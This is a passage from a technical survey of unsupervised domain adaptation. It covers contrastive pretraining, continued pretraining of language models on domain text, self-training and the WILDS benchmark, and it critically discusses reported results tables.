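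- **A shift along the sentiment feature.** If the move to kitchen reviews also adds 1.5 to s, complaints go from −1 to 0.5, and the classifier takes them for praise.

In general, as in the last case, moving from source to target shifts the scores only by the part of the feature change that lies along the classifier's weight vector. A change at right angles to that vector doesn't affect the scores, however large it is. Such a change need not be confined to a separate feature. If someone rotated s and m so that each new feature mixed the two, training with the squared penalty would give the same predictions as before. The feature-sharing test of Glorot and colleagues is therefore stricter than a linear classifier of this kind requires.

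None of this applies when sentiment itself changes, as with "unpredictable" thrillers and kettles.

### Contrastive pretraining

The two-feature example assumes convenient features. Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) showed in *Connect, Not Collapse* how training without labels can produce them. They studied contrastive learning on images, where the source might be sketches and the target photographs. They first pretrained a network on unlabelled images from both domains, without telling it which domain each image came from, so that two altered copies of one image got similar feature vectors and copies of different images got dissimilar ones. They then fine-tuned the network on source labels.

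The alterations do the linking. A random crop may keep as little as 8% of an image, and a scrap of a clock can look much like a scrap of a butterfly. Colour distortion sometimes removes the colour altogether, which makes a photograph look more like a sketch. Shen and colleagues treat the images as points in a network, in which the link between two images is the probability that they turn up as two altered copies of the same original. There are four kinds of link:

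- ρ: same class, same domain (two clock sketches);
- α: same class, different domain (a clock sketch and a clock photo);
- β: different class, same domain (a clock sketch and a butterfly sketch);
- γ: different class, different domain (a clock sketch and a butterfly photo).

Their condition is that ρ is larger than both α and β, and that both are larger than γ. This means an alteration should be less likely to change the class and the domain together than to change either one alone.

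Deleting words from reviews can be viewed the same way, although Shen and colleagues worked only on images. If each word is deleted with probability 1/2, the reviews {good, thrilling} and {good, sturdy} each shrink to {good} a quarter of the time, which links positive book reviews to positive kitchen reviews. Within one domain, a shared product word such as "novel" links positive and negative reviews. A positive book review and a negative kitchen review share little except words like "bought".

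### A case with four images

Take one clock sketch, one butterfly sketch, one clock photo and one butterfly photo. Suppose an alteration leaves an image as it is with probability 0.6, changes only its domain with probability 0.2, changes only its class with probability 0.15, and changes both with probability 0.05. The link between two images is the average, over the four possible originals, of the probability that two alterations produce this pair. For the clock sketch and the clock photo,

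α = ¼ (0.6·0.2 + 0.2·0.6 + 0.15·0.05 + 0.05·0.15) = 0.064,

and in the same way ρ = 0.106, β = 0.050 and γ = 0.030, so the condition holds.

For the theory, Shen and colleagues use a version of the contrastive loss with an exact solution,

−2 E[φ(x)·φ(x⁺)] + E[(φ(x)·φ(x′))²],

where x and x⁺ are altered copies of one image and x and x′ are two random images. The features that minimize it come from the eigenvectors of the table of links, strongest first. With four images there are only four such patterns:

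| Pattern | Strength | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant: the same for all images | ρ + α + β + γ | 0.2500 |
| Class: clocks against butterflies | ρ + α − β − γ | 0.0900 |
| Domain: sketches against photos | ρ − α + β − γ | 0.0625 |
| Mixed: clock sketch and butterfly photo against the other two | ρ − α − β + γ | 0.0225 |

A network with three features keeps the three strongest patterns and drops the mixed one. Up to a rotation, the features are:

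| Image | Constant | Domain | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock sketch | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Butterfly sketch | 1 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Clock photo | 1 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| Butterfly photo | 1 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

In the two-feature example, the domain feature separates sketches from photos perfectly, so the proxy A-distance is 2. But that feature is constant among the sketches, so a regularized classifier trained on them uses the class feature and classifies both photos correctly.

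If we swap two of the probabilities, so that an alteration changes only the domain with probability 0.05 and changes both domain and class with probability 0.2, the link α falls to 0.030 and γ rises to 0.064. The class pattern becomes the weakest, and the network learns the mixed pattern instead. The clock photo now has the same value as the butterfly sketch, and a classifier trained on sketches misclassifies both photos.

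In this example, the condition α > γ matters more than β > γ. If β is smaller than γ but α is still larger, the network drops the domain pattern and keeps the class and mixed patterns, which agree on sketches and disagree on photos. The class pattern is stronger because α > γ, so the classifier gives it more weight and still labels the photos correctly, though by a smaller margin. Shen and colleagues mention a follow-up that proves transfer in a more general setting and needs only α > γ.

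Their main theorem covers any number of classes r, with n images for each combination of class and domain and links drawn at random with the four probabilities. Under the full condition, with r + 1 features, the target error of a regularized linear classifier trained on the source shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and it shrinks faster the further α and β lie above γ. They also show that a linear classifier on the same features can recognize the domain, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. They call the setup "highly stylized", partly because it requires all images to be equally probable. It also keeps the pretrained features fixed, whereas in their experiments they fine-tune the whole network.

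### What they measured

The table shows target accuracy in percent. The DomainNet figure is an average over 12 pairs of image styles. SENTRY is a self-training method, meaning it learns from its own predictions on the target. Shen and colleagues ran each of the other methods with its usual alterations and with the stronger ones from contrastive learning, and the table gives the better result.

| Data | Source training only | DANN | SENTRY | Contrastive pretraining |
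|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 37.7 | 45.8 | 31.6 | 44.9 |
| Living-17 | 63.3 | 71.3 | 75.5 | 75.1 |
| Entity-30 | 52.7 | 57.5 | 58.9 | 62.0 |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 57.4 | 55.2 | 53.8 | 75.4 |

Contrastive pretraining beat plain source training everywhere and roughly matched or beat the best adaptation method, yet its features reveal more about the domain than DANN's. On DomainNet, a classifier that had to identify which of two domains an image came from, using images of a single class, was wrong 7.5% of the time with contrastive features and 13.6% with DANN's. These error rates give proxy A-distances of 1.70 and 1.45. On Living-17, the distances were 1.49 and 1.28.

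To check the condition on real images, they estimated each link by the error of a classifier trained to separate two groups of altered images, such as clock sketches and clock photos. A higher error means a stronger link. On DomainNet the errors were 27.4% for α, 32.9% for β and 25.1% for γ. On Living-17 they were 36.6%, 21.4% and 19.6%. Both orderings fit the theory, but some of the gaps are small. Across the 12 DomainNet pairs, a formula built from α/γ and β/γ explained 78% of the variation in accuracy for contrastive pretraining, after adjusting for the difficulty of each target, but only 21% on average for methods without it. Nearly all the weight fell on α/γ. A two-parameter fit to 12 points is weak evidence on its own.

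In a more convincing intervention on Living-17, researchers trained a domain classifier and pretrained only on the images it classified most confidently, which are the least likely to link the domains. Target accuracy was consistently 4% to 16% lower than with random subsets of the same size.

The weights of a domain classifier were nearly at right angles to those of the class classifiers, with an average cosine below 0.02. But two random directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions also have a cosine of about 0.02. It is more informative to compare the weights learned for the same class from source labels and from target labels. Their cosine was 0.40 on Living-17 and 0.19 on DomainNet, well above chance but far from 1.

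### When generic alterations do not link the domains

Cropping and recolouring cannot connect the source and target domains under every shift. *Connect Later* (Qu and Xie, 2024) compared two data sets from the WILDS benchmark. In iWildCam, a model identifies 182 animal species in pictures from automatic cameras, and the target is 48 cameras without labels. In Camelyon17, a model detects tumours in tissue slides from new hospitals. Pretraining followed by ordinary fine-tuning raised target accuracy on the slides from 65.2% to 91.4%, but raised macro-F1 on the camera pictures only from 30.4 to 31.2.

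Qu and Xie attribute the difference to the links:

| Data set | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 0.116 | 0.071 | 0.076 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.160 | 0.198 | 0.152 |

On iWildCam β is below γ, which violates the condition of Shen and colleagues. I do not find this explanation very strong, because the gap is half a percentage point of classifier error, averaged over 15 pairs of groups. The weaker condition, α > γ, holds on iWildCam by a wide margin, and α/γ is higher there (1.53) than on Camelyon17 (1.05), although that ratio mattered most on DomainNet. A simpler possible explanation is that the iWildCam network learned its features from ImageNet, a general image collection, so its pretraining included neither domain and could not link them, whereas the Camelyon17 network learned from unlabelled slides in the benchmark itself.

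Their remedy works whichever explanation is right. They keep the generic pretraining and then fine-tune on source examples altered to resemble the target. This requires knowing what changes between the domains. For the cameras, they paste the animal onto a background from another camera that has recorded the same species. For the slides, they vary the stain colours. In two astronomy tasks, the labelled objects are bright and close, so they simulate how each would look from further away.

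| Target result | Cameras (macro-F1) | Slides (accuracy) | Astronomical objects (accuracy) | Redshift (error, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source training from scratch | 30.4 | 65.2% | 61.3% | 0.320 |
| Pretraining, ordinary fine-tuning | 31.2 | 91.4% | 67.8% | 0.277 |
| Targeted alterations, no pretraining | 36.1 | 90.5% | 67.5% | 0.286 |
| Pretraining and targeted alterations | 36.9 | 94.9% | 79.9% | 0.247 |

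On the cameras, nearly all the gain comes from the targeted alterations, and the last 0.8 points are within the margin of error. On the astronomical objects, each ingredient alone adds about 6 points, but the two together add almost 19. For comparison, DANN scored 31.9 on the cameras and 64.5% on the slides.

The pretraining in the astronomy tasks was closer to a denoising autoencoder than to contrastive learning. Qu and Xie hid some of the measurements and trained the network to restore them, and hiding 60% worked best. They suggest that hiding too much strengthens the links between all groups, including groups that should stay apart.

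### Adding alignment to contrastive pretraining

If contrastive features transfer without hiding the domain, hiding it as well might help further or undo the benefit. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) combine contrastive learning with hiding the domain in *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, a separate paper from their work on importance weighting. They pretrain on unlabelled data from both domains with a contrastive loss plus DANN's adversarial term, freeze the features, and fit a predictor to the source labels.

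Their guarantee assumes that the features have the same distribution in both domains and that the label has the same distribution given the features. Together, these assumptions imply that class proportions are also equal across domains. Source and target error are then equal for every predictor that uses the features, so the guarantee only has to bound the error of learning from finite data. Features that reveal the domain, like those of Shen and colleagues, violate the first assumption, and alignment that reverses the labels, as in the example of Zhao and colleagues, violates the second.

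If there are enough unlabelled data, the resulting bound depends on the number of features and not on the size of the input. But the condition requires far more data than anyone could collect, about 100⁹⁵ unlabelled images for 32 by 32 pixel colour images, 64 features, 100 labelled images and the lowest smoothness the result allows.

The experiments with networks trained from scratch are mixed. These are mean target accuracies over six transfers on each of two collections of images of everyday objects:

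| Method | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, source training only | 15.3% | 9.7% |
| ResNet, DANN | 29.1% | 9.3% |
| ResNet, contrastive and adversarial | 24.7% | 7.4% |
| Vision transformer, source training only | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| Vision transformer, contrastive and adversarial | 21.6% | 9.2% |

On Office-31, the ResNet version was the most accurate of the four ResNet methods on four of the six transfers, by 0.3 to 3.4 points. It lost to DANN by 16 and 19 points on the two transfers between webcam and digital-camera pictures. On Office-Home it did worse than plain source training on all six transfers. Most of these accuracies are too low for practical use, and differences of a point or two mean little. Jiao and colleagues call the gains clear, which seems generous. They leave the most relevant comparison here, the same pretraining with and without the adversarial term, for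 later work.

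## Pretraining on unlabelled data from the target domain

The networks in the Office experiments were trained from scratch on a few thousand images. Developers today normally start from a model pretrained on a large general dataset. That dataset may include plenty of text or images like those in the target domain, so it is unclear whether unlabelled target data still help.

### Continued pretraining on domain text

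RoBERTa learned by predicting hidden words in 160 gigabytes of English text. Continued pretraining does the same with documents from one field before fine-tuning on labelled data. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) did this for biomedical papers, computer-science papers, news and Amazon reviews, using 2 to 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from each. They then fine-tuned each adapted model on two classification tasks from its field.

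As a control, "Don't Stop Pretraining" also adapted RoBERTa to an unrelated field, for example by pretraining it on biomedical papers before using it on the review tasks. Another variant, which needed less compute, continued pretraining only on the task's own training texts, without their labels. The F1 scores in the table are averages over five runs.

| Task | RoBERTa | Plus its own field | Plus an unrelated field | Plus the task's texts |
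|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical–protein relations | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 | 82.6 |
| Sentence roles in medical abstracts | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.7 |
| Purpose of a citation | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| Relations in computer-science papers | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 79.3 |
| Partisan news | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 | 90.4 |
| News topics | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 94.5 |
| Helpfulness of reviews | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 | 68.5 |
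| Film-review sentiment | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 | 95.5 |

The gains are largest in computer science, whose vocabulary differs a lot from that of RoBERTa's original training text. However, the 12-point gain on citations was measured on only 139 test examples, and the baseline's score had a standard deviation of 5.8 points across runs. The news topic task gained nothing, and news was already part of RoBERTa's training text.

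Pretraining on text from the wrong domain lowered the score on five of the eight tasks. The 10-point drop on partisan news is unreliable because that test set has only 65 articles. The smaller drop on film reviews is more reliable because it was measured on 25,000 test reviews.

The kind of text mattered more than the amount. With 500 labelled sentences from medical abstracts, RoBERTa scored 79.3 on the sentence-role task. Continued pretraining on those 500 sentences raised the score to 79.8, and adding about 185,000 similar sentences from the biomedical collection raised it to 81.7. Pretraining on the whole 47-gigabyte collection raised it to 82.5, but pretraining on only 27 megabytes of unlabelled sentences from the task's own data set raised it to 83.4.

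These experiments all fine-tune on labels from the target domain, so they show that continued pretraining lowers the in-domain error e(T,T) but cannot show whether it lowers the transfer error e(S,T).

### When only the source has labels

In *How Useful is Continued Pre-Training for Generative Unsupervised Domain Adaptation?*, Uppaal, Li and Hu (2024) tested continued pre-training on 40 pairs of domains, using T5, a language model that writes out its answers as text. Half were pairs of Amazon product categories. The other half came from a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, with domains such as fiction and government documents. T5 first filled in blanks in unlabelled source and target text, then learned the task from source labels.

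For one pair, with clothing reviews as the source and film reviews as the target, they varied the text used in the first phase:

| Text for continued pretraining | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | 93.3% | 76.5% |
| Target only | 92.9% | 82.3% |
| Source and target | 93.5% | 83.3% |

Pretraining on target text cut the target error from 23.5% to 16.7% and left the source error almost unchanged, so a general improvement in the model cannot explain the result. The comparison covers only one pair of domains, but it isolates the effect of target text better than most.

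Over all 40 domain pairs, they compared continued pretraining with UDAPTER, which trains the features to have similar distributions in both domains. The two performed about equally on the reviews, at 89.3% for continued pretraining and 89.0% for UDAPTER, but continued pretraining did better on the sentence pairs, at 74.1% against 70.2%. Its results also varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation on the reviews of 0.5 points against 2.2 for UDAPTER. A model fine-tuned with labels from both domains reached 92.7% on the reviews and 78.1% on the sentence pairs, so continued pretraining did not recover all of the performance lost to domain shift. A plot of the features suggested that continued pretraining had not made them domain-invariant.

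Uppaal and colleagues also tested why learning to fill in blanks helps with classification. As with denoising autoencoders, the idea is that restoring "loved" in a film review requires attention to words such as "fascinating". They pretrained some models to restore the words most closely associated with a label and others to restore the words least associated with one. They then trained the models on few labels, so most of the task-relevant information had to come from pretraining. Restoring the label-related words gave much better accuracy on the target domain than restoring the others.

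Hiding words at random worked best on the target domain, although not on the source. The words that signal sentiment differ between clothing and films, and random hiding covers both sets, whereas choosing words by their association with source labels would favour the clothing vocabulary.

### Large language models and specialist fields

More recent studies test whether large language models still gain from further pretraining on a field's documents, and what they lose on other tasks. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining eight Qwen chat models, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights each, on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web pages. They then merged each adapted model's weights with those of the original to preserve its ability to follow instructions.

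They tested 18 checkpoints of each model on medical exam questions and on free-text answers, which another language model compared with the original model's answers. The free-text scores reached 90% of their eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, whereas exam accuracy took 3.5 billion. Clarity and helpfulness levelled off early, while factual accuracy kept improving until the end, so a developer who judged by how the answers read would stop training too soon. The estimates for individual models are imprecise, and with six models to compare, the difference in speed falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

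The gains were uneven. The smallest Qwen2.5 model finished slightly below its original on the exam questions. On health conversations graded on physician-written criteria, only two of the eight models finished above their originals. The 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model did much better in direct comparisons with an unadapted model twice its size, where its score rose from 0.26 to 0.46 (0.5 would mean they were evenly matched). Doll and colleagues found no serious loss on general benchmarks.

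*EvoLM* (2025), by contrast, found that results on general tasks kept falling as a model trained on more text from one field. It took a model with 1 billion weights, pretrained on 160 billion tokens, and continued pretraining it on up to 50 billion more from that field. Results in the field kept improving as the amount grew. Mixing some of the original general text back in, which researchers call replay, reduced the decline on general tasks. A share of about 5% worked best, and much smaller or larger shares did worse.

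The amount of new text probably explains part of the disagreement. Fifty billion tokens is nearly a third of what that model had trained on before. *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (2025) describes training models with 1 and 3 billion weights on far less new text, 400 million tokens of company filings to the US securities regulator. Their prediction loss fell on filings and stayed flat on general text. The paper attributes this to filings being a fairly narrow shift from ordinary English. These losses do not show whether the models got better at any financial task.

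*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) compares Qwen2.5 models specialized for programming and for mathematics with their general versions. The specialized models showed low to moderate forgetting, with more in the mathematics models and less in larger models. Gains in the specialist field rarely improved performance in other areas.

Developers who pretrain their own model, rather than download a finished one, can avoid part of this problem by mixing a small share of specialist text into general pretraining from the start. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) tests this with music, chemistry and mathematical proofs. At a share of 5%, the model sees each specialist document about 33 times. After fine-tuning on the same specialist text, models pretrained with larger shares had lower loss on both specialist and general text than models that saw specialist text only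 during fine-tuning.

### New hospitals, countries and cameras

Product categories and academic fields are convenient test cases, but many shifts in practice come from a new place or a new instrument. WILDS is a collection of data sets built around such shifts. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of them and compared three ways of using the new data:

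- For alignment, they tested DANN and CORAL.
- Self-training methods train the model on its own guesses for unlabelled examples. They tested Pseudo-Label, FixMatch and Noisy Student.
- For pretraining, they used a contrastive method called SwAV on images and the restoring of hidden words on text.

Each column below shows the best target score of any method in its group, which favours groups with several methods. Higher is better in every row, but the measures differ between rows. A dash means the group was not tested.

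| Data set and shift | Source labels only | Alignment | Self-training | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17: tumours, new hospital | 82.0 | 77.9 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| FMoW: land use, later years, worst region | 34.8 | 34.6 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| iWildCam: animals, new cameras | 32.2 | 31.9 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
| PovertyMap: wealth, new countries (correlation) | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| GlobalWheat: wheat heads, new fields | 50.5 | – | 49.3 | – |
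| OGB-MolPCBA: activity of new molecules | 28.3 | 26.6 | 27.5 | – |
| CivilComments: toxic comments, worst group | 66.6 | – | 66.9 | 65.7 |
| Amazon: star ratings, new reviewers | 54.2 | 53.3 | 52.3 | 53.9 |

Unlabelled data clearly helped only on the tumour slides and the satellite pictures of land use, and alignment never helped. On the wealth maps, every method did worse than source training. Even pretraining, the best method, scored 0.04 lower, although it had unlabelled pictures from the target countries. That gap is smaller than the variation between runs, but alignment's gap of 0.13 is not. Faulty code is unlikely to explain these results, because the same methods, apart from CORAL, beat source training when Sagawa and colleagues tested them on a transfer from photographs to sketches.

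Pretraining seems to work when its task happens to fit the shift. Slides from different hospitals differ mainly in stain colour, and the image alterations in these experiments include random colour changes. Adding the alterations to ordinary source training raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0% without any unlabelled data. Qu and Xie's earlier 26-point gain on the slides was over a network trained without altered images, but over the stronger baseline here, pretraining gains about 9 points.

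Other shifts have no such ready-made alteration. The wealth maps come from pictures with seven colour channels, while most alterations were designed for ordinary photographs. Cropping a picture of a wheat field can remove the objects the model must find, so Sagawa and colleagues did not use contrastive pretraining on those pictures. The camera data had a different problem, since none of the unlabelled pictures came from the target cameras.

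On the two text collections, training with true labels for the extra data raised the score by only 2.8 points on the comments and 2.2 on the reviews, so no unlabelled method could have been expected to help much. The starting model had also been trained on similar text. For land use, however, true labels raised the score in the worst region from 34.8% to 58.7%, and the best unlabelled method achieved about an eighth of that gain.

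Some of these results have since improved. Qu and Xie report 93.8% on the slides and 34.5 on the cameras for a newer method called ICON, and their own targeted alterations scored higher on both. The largest improvement on the cameras came from CLIP, a bigger network trained on captioned pictures from the internet. It scored 42.8 after ordinary fine-tuning and 44.2 with targeted alterations. The 2021 network reached 44.0 only with true labels for all the extra camera pictures.

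### Self-training compared with pretraining

Pretraining and self-training both use unlabelled target data, but self-training uses the source labels from the start. Consider a classifier trained on book reviews that has learned weights for "good" and "bad" but not for "sturdy". It labels a kitchen review containing "good" and "sturdy" as positive. After training on that guess, it gives "sturdy" a positive weight and can classify a review that contains only "sturdy". When a shared word changes meaning, as "long" does between books and batteries, the first guesses are wrong, and self-training spreads the mistake to other words, as autoencoder features do.

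How the guessed labels are updated also matters. FixMatch revises them continually from the start of training, while Noisy Student first trains a model to completion and then revises them much less often. On the slides, FixMatch reached 71.0% accuracy and Noisy Student 86.7%. Neither self-training nor pretraining is better on every dataset. Noisy Student beat pretraining on land use but lost to it on the slides. In the astronomy tasks of Qu and Xie, self-training classified 65.2% of objects correctly, against 67.8% for pretraining with ordinary fine-tuning.

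In *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023) pretrained a network with SwAV on unlabelled source and target images, trained it on source labels, and used its predictions as the first pseudo-labels for FixMatch, a self-training method. All networks started from random weights. The table shows target accuracy in percent.

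| Data | Source labels only | Self-training | Contrastive pretraining | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 60.3 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 82.2 |
| Nonliving-26 | 45.5 | 56.8 | 57.0 | 62.2 |
| Entity-13 | 68.3 | 77.9 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| Entity-30 | 55.8 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 72.0 |
| FMoW (land use) | 56.5 | 56.8 | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| VisDA (synthetic to real images) | 20.9 | 38.0 | 63.5 | 70.1 |
| Office-Home | 9.5 | 10.5 | 22.6 | 27.1 |
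| CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 | 74.3 | 78.2 | 77.5 | 79.9 |
| Average | 48.9 | 57.0 | 62.4 | 67.6 |

The combination performed best on every data set. On Office-Home, the source-trained network was wrong nine times out of ten, so it had few correct guesses to learn from, and self-training alone added one point. Poor initial guesses don't fully explain the small gain, because self-training also added almost nothing on land use, where the network started at 56.5% accuracy.

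Two further experiments show that the benefit comes from the shift itself. When the labelled and unlabelled images came from the same domain, adding self-training to pretraining raised average accuracy only from 79.3% to 80.1%. When pretraining used only source images, adding self-training gave about the same average accuracy as ordinary contrastive pretraining alone, 5 points below the full combination, so the target images help in both pretraining and self-training.

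To explain this, Garg and colleagues analyse a simple model. One feature is 0.5 for positive examples and −0.5 for negative ones in both domains. Twenty others are 1 for positive and −1 for negative examples in the source, but are pure noise in the target. A linear classifier that separates the source classes as widely as possible weights the features in proportion to their values for positive source examples. On a target example, its score is 0.25 in the correct direction plus noise with a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5, so it is right 52% of the time. Self-training on predictions this close to chance gives the classifier almost no reliable information to learn from.

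Contrastive pretraining on both domains strengthens the reliable feature relative to the misleading ones. A classifier trained on the source still uses the misleading features, but its predictions on the target improve. Self-training on target examples then shrinks the weights of the misleading features, because they are unrelated to the class in that domain.

The measurements on real images fit this account. With the features frozen, contrastive pretraining mainly raised the accuracy a linear classifier could reach with target labels, which lowers e(T,T). Self-training mainly improved the classifier trained on source labels, which narrows the target drop. The analysis assumes equal class proportions in both domains, so it doesn't cover shifts like the one from music to software reviews.

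### Small target samples and choice of settings

All of these methods need a reasonable amount of target data. Kim and colleagues note that with few target examples, estimates of the distance between domains become unreliable and the model's guessed labels become noisy. A new hospital has a large archive of slides, but a new clinic may have only a few dozen. Pretraining on the clinic's slides alone would give the network little to learn from, and pooling them with source data makes them a tiny share of the total.

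The settings are hard to tune without target labels. Sagawa and colleagues found few gains even though they tuned on labelled data from additional domains, such as another hospital, which many developers would not have. Garg and colleagues used held-out source data and kept the recommended settings for each algorithm. One advantage of pretraining is that its loss can be measured on unlabelled target data, but that loss is only a rough guide to performance on the task. In the RoBERTa experiments, it fell by 25% on biomedical papers and by 18% on computer-science papers, but performance improved more on the computer-science tasks.

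Developers who choose pretraining settings by source accuracy can miss that a setting works badly on the target. Uppaal and colleagues varied the share of words that T5 had to restore, which is normally 15%. As the share rose, source accuracy largely held up, while target accuracy fell rapidly. They suggest that hiding more words leaves the model less target text to learn from, and that source labels can make up for this only in the source domain.

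## Pretraining on large general collections

A clinic with too few slides to pretrain on can instead download a network that someone else pretrained on millions of general images and fine-tune it on labelled slides from other hospitals. If that network beats one trained from scratch, there are three possible reasons:

- **More data.** Training on more images of almost any kind may improve the features.
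- **Coverage.** The general collection may happen to include images like those in the target, or labels for the target's classes.
- **The objective.** Learning without labels may itself produce features that transfer better.

Most comparisons change at least two of these at once. Many popular pretrained models also learned from human annotations, so their success says little about unsupervised learning:

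| Models | What they learned from | Unsupervised? |
|---|---|---|
| Most ResNet, Swin and ConvNeXt networks | Images with class labels | No |
| CLIP, ALBEF | Images with captions (ALBEF also used ImageNet) | No |
| SwAV, MoCo, DINO, SimCLR | Images only | Yes |
| RoBERTa, T5 before fine-tuning | Text only | Yes |

Coverage is especially hard to rule out for language models because, as Tran and colleagues warned, the training text may include the test examples.

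### Bigger networks, more images and finer labels

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Broad Study of Pre-training for Domain Generalization and Adaptation*, compared dozens of public pretrained networks. They fine-tuned each network on labelled photographs, chose the learning rate and optimizer on held-out source images, and tested the network on other styles, such as paintings and sketches. Of the four data sets, Office-Home and DomainNet show mostly everyday objects, CUB has 200 bird species, and the last is the iWildCam camera data. The table gives target accuracy in percent, averaged over the target styles.

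| Network | Pretraining images | Office-Home | Birds | Cameras | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 64.1 | 42.3 | 70.7 | 30.2 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 1.2 million | 68.6 | 43.7 | 76.2 | 36.2 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 14.1 million | 83.5 | 71.9 | 81.5 | 45.3 |
| ConvNeXt-XL with CDAN | 14.1 million | 89.5 | 83.7 | 82.5 | 51.2 |

On Office-Home, ConvNeXt-XL without adaptation beat the best published adaptation result, 72.8% with a ResNet-50, by 10.7 points. The two networks differ in size, design and the labelled images they were trained on, so the gap reflects all three. Part of it also comes from weak baselines. The plain ResNet-50 that Kim and colleagues fine-tuned themselves reached 64.1%, slightly more than the published 63.9% for DANN.

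In a more controlled test by Kim and colleagues, moving one ConvNeXt network from ImageNet-1K (1.2 million images in 1,000 classes) to ImageNet-22K (14.1 million in 22,000 classes) raised accuracy on the birds by 19.8 points. A network trained on ImageNet-1K plus the far larger JFT-300M collection gained less on the birds. It had learned from its own guesses on the extra images, and Kim and colleagues suggest it gained less because those guesses covered only 1,000 classes. The networks differ in design, so the comparison is loose, but it points to fine-grained labels more than to the number of images. The results for ALBEF, which was trained on captions, also fit this explanation, since it had the best DomainNet score, 50.3%, but did much worse on birds.

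Coverage clearly helps in Office-Home and DomainNet, which share many classes with ImageNet, such as chairs, clocks and tables. A network that has already learned to classify clocks needs the source labels for little more than mapping that category to the right output.

Adaptation could still help when the features were better. CDAN added 6 points on Office-Home and almost 12 on the bird dataset. On average, it also beat three newer methods that had looked better on ResNets. DANN, however, cut accuracy on the camera dataset from 81.5% to 66.2%. Kim and colleagues also report that every method hurt transfer to clip art, but this appears to be an error. Two of their tables list the unadapted accuracies for art and clip art in opposite orders, and with the more plausible order, CDAN improves both.

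### The same images with different objectives

One of their comparisons isolates the objective, because the network (ResNet-50) and the 1.2 million pretraining images stay the same:

| Pretraining objective | Office-Home | Birds | Cameras | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 64.1 | 42.3 | 70.7 | 30.2 |
| MoCo | 53.7 | 37.1 | 67.9 | 28.0 |
| SwAV | 56.5 | 39.2 | 68.4 | 30.7 |
| DINO | 56.6 | 37.2 | 67.6 | 23.1 |

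Pretraining with class labels did better than pretraining without them on every data set except DomainNet, where SwAV led by half a point. In a larger network, combining supervised pretraining with BEiT, which learns without labels by restoring hidden parts of images, raised scores by about 2 points on three data sets and lowered them by 1.4 on Office-Home, compared with supervised pretraining alone.

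Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, used no general pretraining. They trained models on the same source images with eight methods: four autoencoders, three methods that bring the representations of altered copies of an image together (SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL), and ordinary supervised training. They then froze the features and trained a linear classifier on them.

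In one test, each image joins a handwritten digit to a picture of a car or a plane. In the source, every 0 comes with a car and every 1 with a plane, while the target pairs them at random. In another test, a shape's colour identifies which of three shapes it is in the source but not in the target. The tests also include the tumour slides and satellite pictures from WILDS.

Their headline accuracies come from a classifier trained on a small number of target labels, which unsupervised adaptation does not allow. They also report how much accuracy falls when the classifier has source labels instead, so both versions can be worked out:

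| Test | Labels for the classifier | Autoencoders | Altered copies | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car or plane | Target | 79.9 | 86.1 | 51.5 |
| | Source | 50.6 | 51.3 | 50.7 |
| Shape | Target | 52.5 | 82.7 | 44.0 |
| | Source | 33.4 | 33.4 | 33.3 |
| Tumour slides | Target | 86.9 | 89.8 | 86.8 |
| | Source | 55.2 | 81.0 | 79.4 |
| Land use, worst region | Target | 22.8 | 29.6 | 35.6 |
| | Source | 15.5 | 22.3 | 28.7 |

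In the two artificial tests, unsupervised features keep information about the object, while supervised training mostly discards it because the digit or the colour is enough to fit the labels. But with only source labels, every method performs at chance, because those labels are equally consistent with "car" and with "0", and the classifier uses the simpler cue.

Shi and colleagues conclude that unsupervised features are more robust, largely because of a measure they call shift sensitivity. This is source accuracy with a source-trained classifier minus target accuracy with a target-trained one. In this report's terms, it is e(T,T) − e(S,S) for fixed features, the part of the source drop that does not measure transfer. They subtract the target drop as "linear head bias". On the slides, the target drop was 31.7 points for the autoencoders and 7.4 for supervised training, so the features they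 rate as least sensitive to the shift lost the most when the labels came from the source. For a developer without target labels, the unsupervised objective alone helped by about 2 points on the slides and hurt on land use.

### Effective robustness

A pretrained network often scores higher on both the source and target domains. To tell whether it also copes better with the shift, we need to know what target accuracy to expect from its source accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours to vision transformers, and plotted each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy. On many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a line. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected to replicate the original, the line explained 99.6% of the variation.

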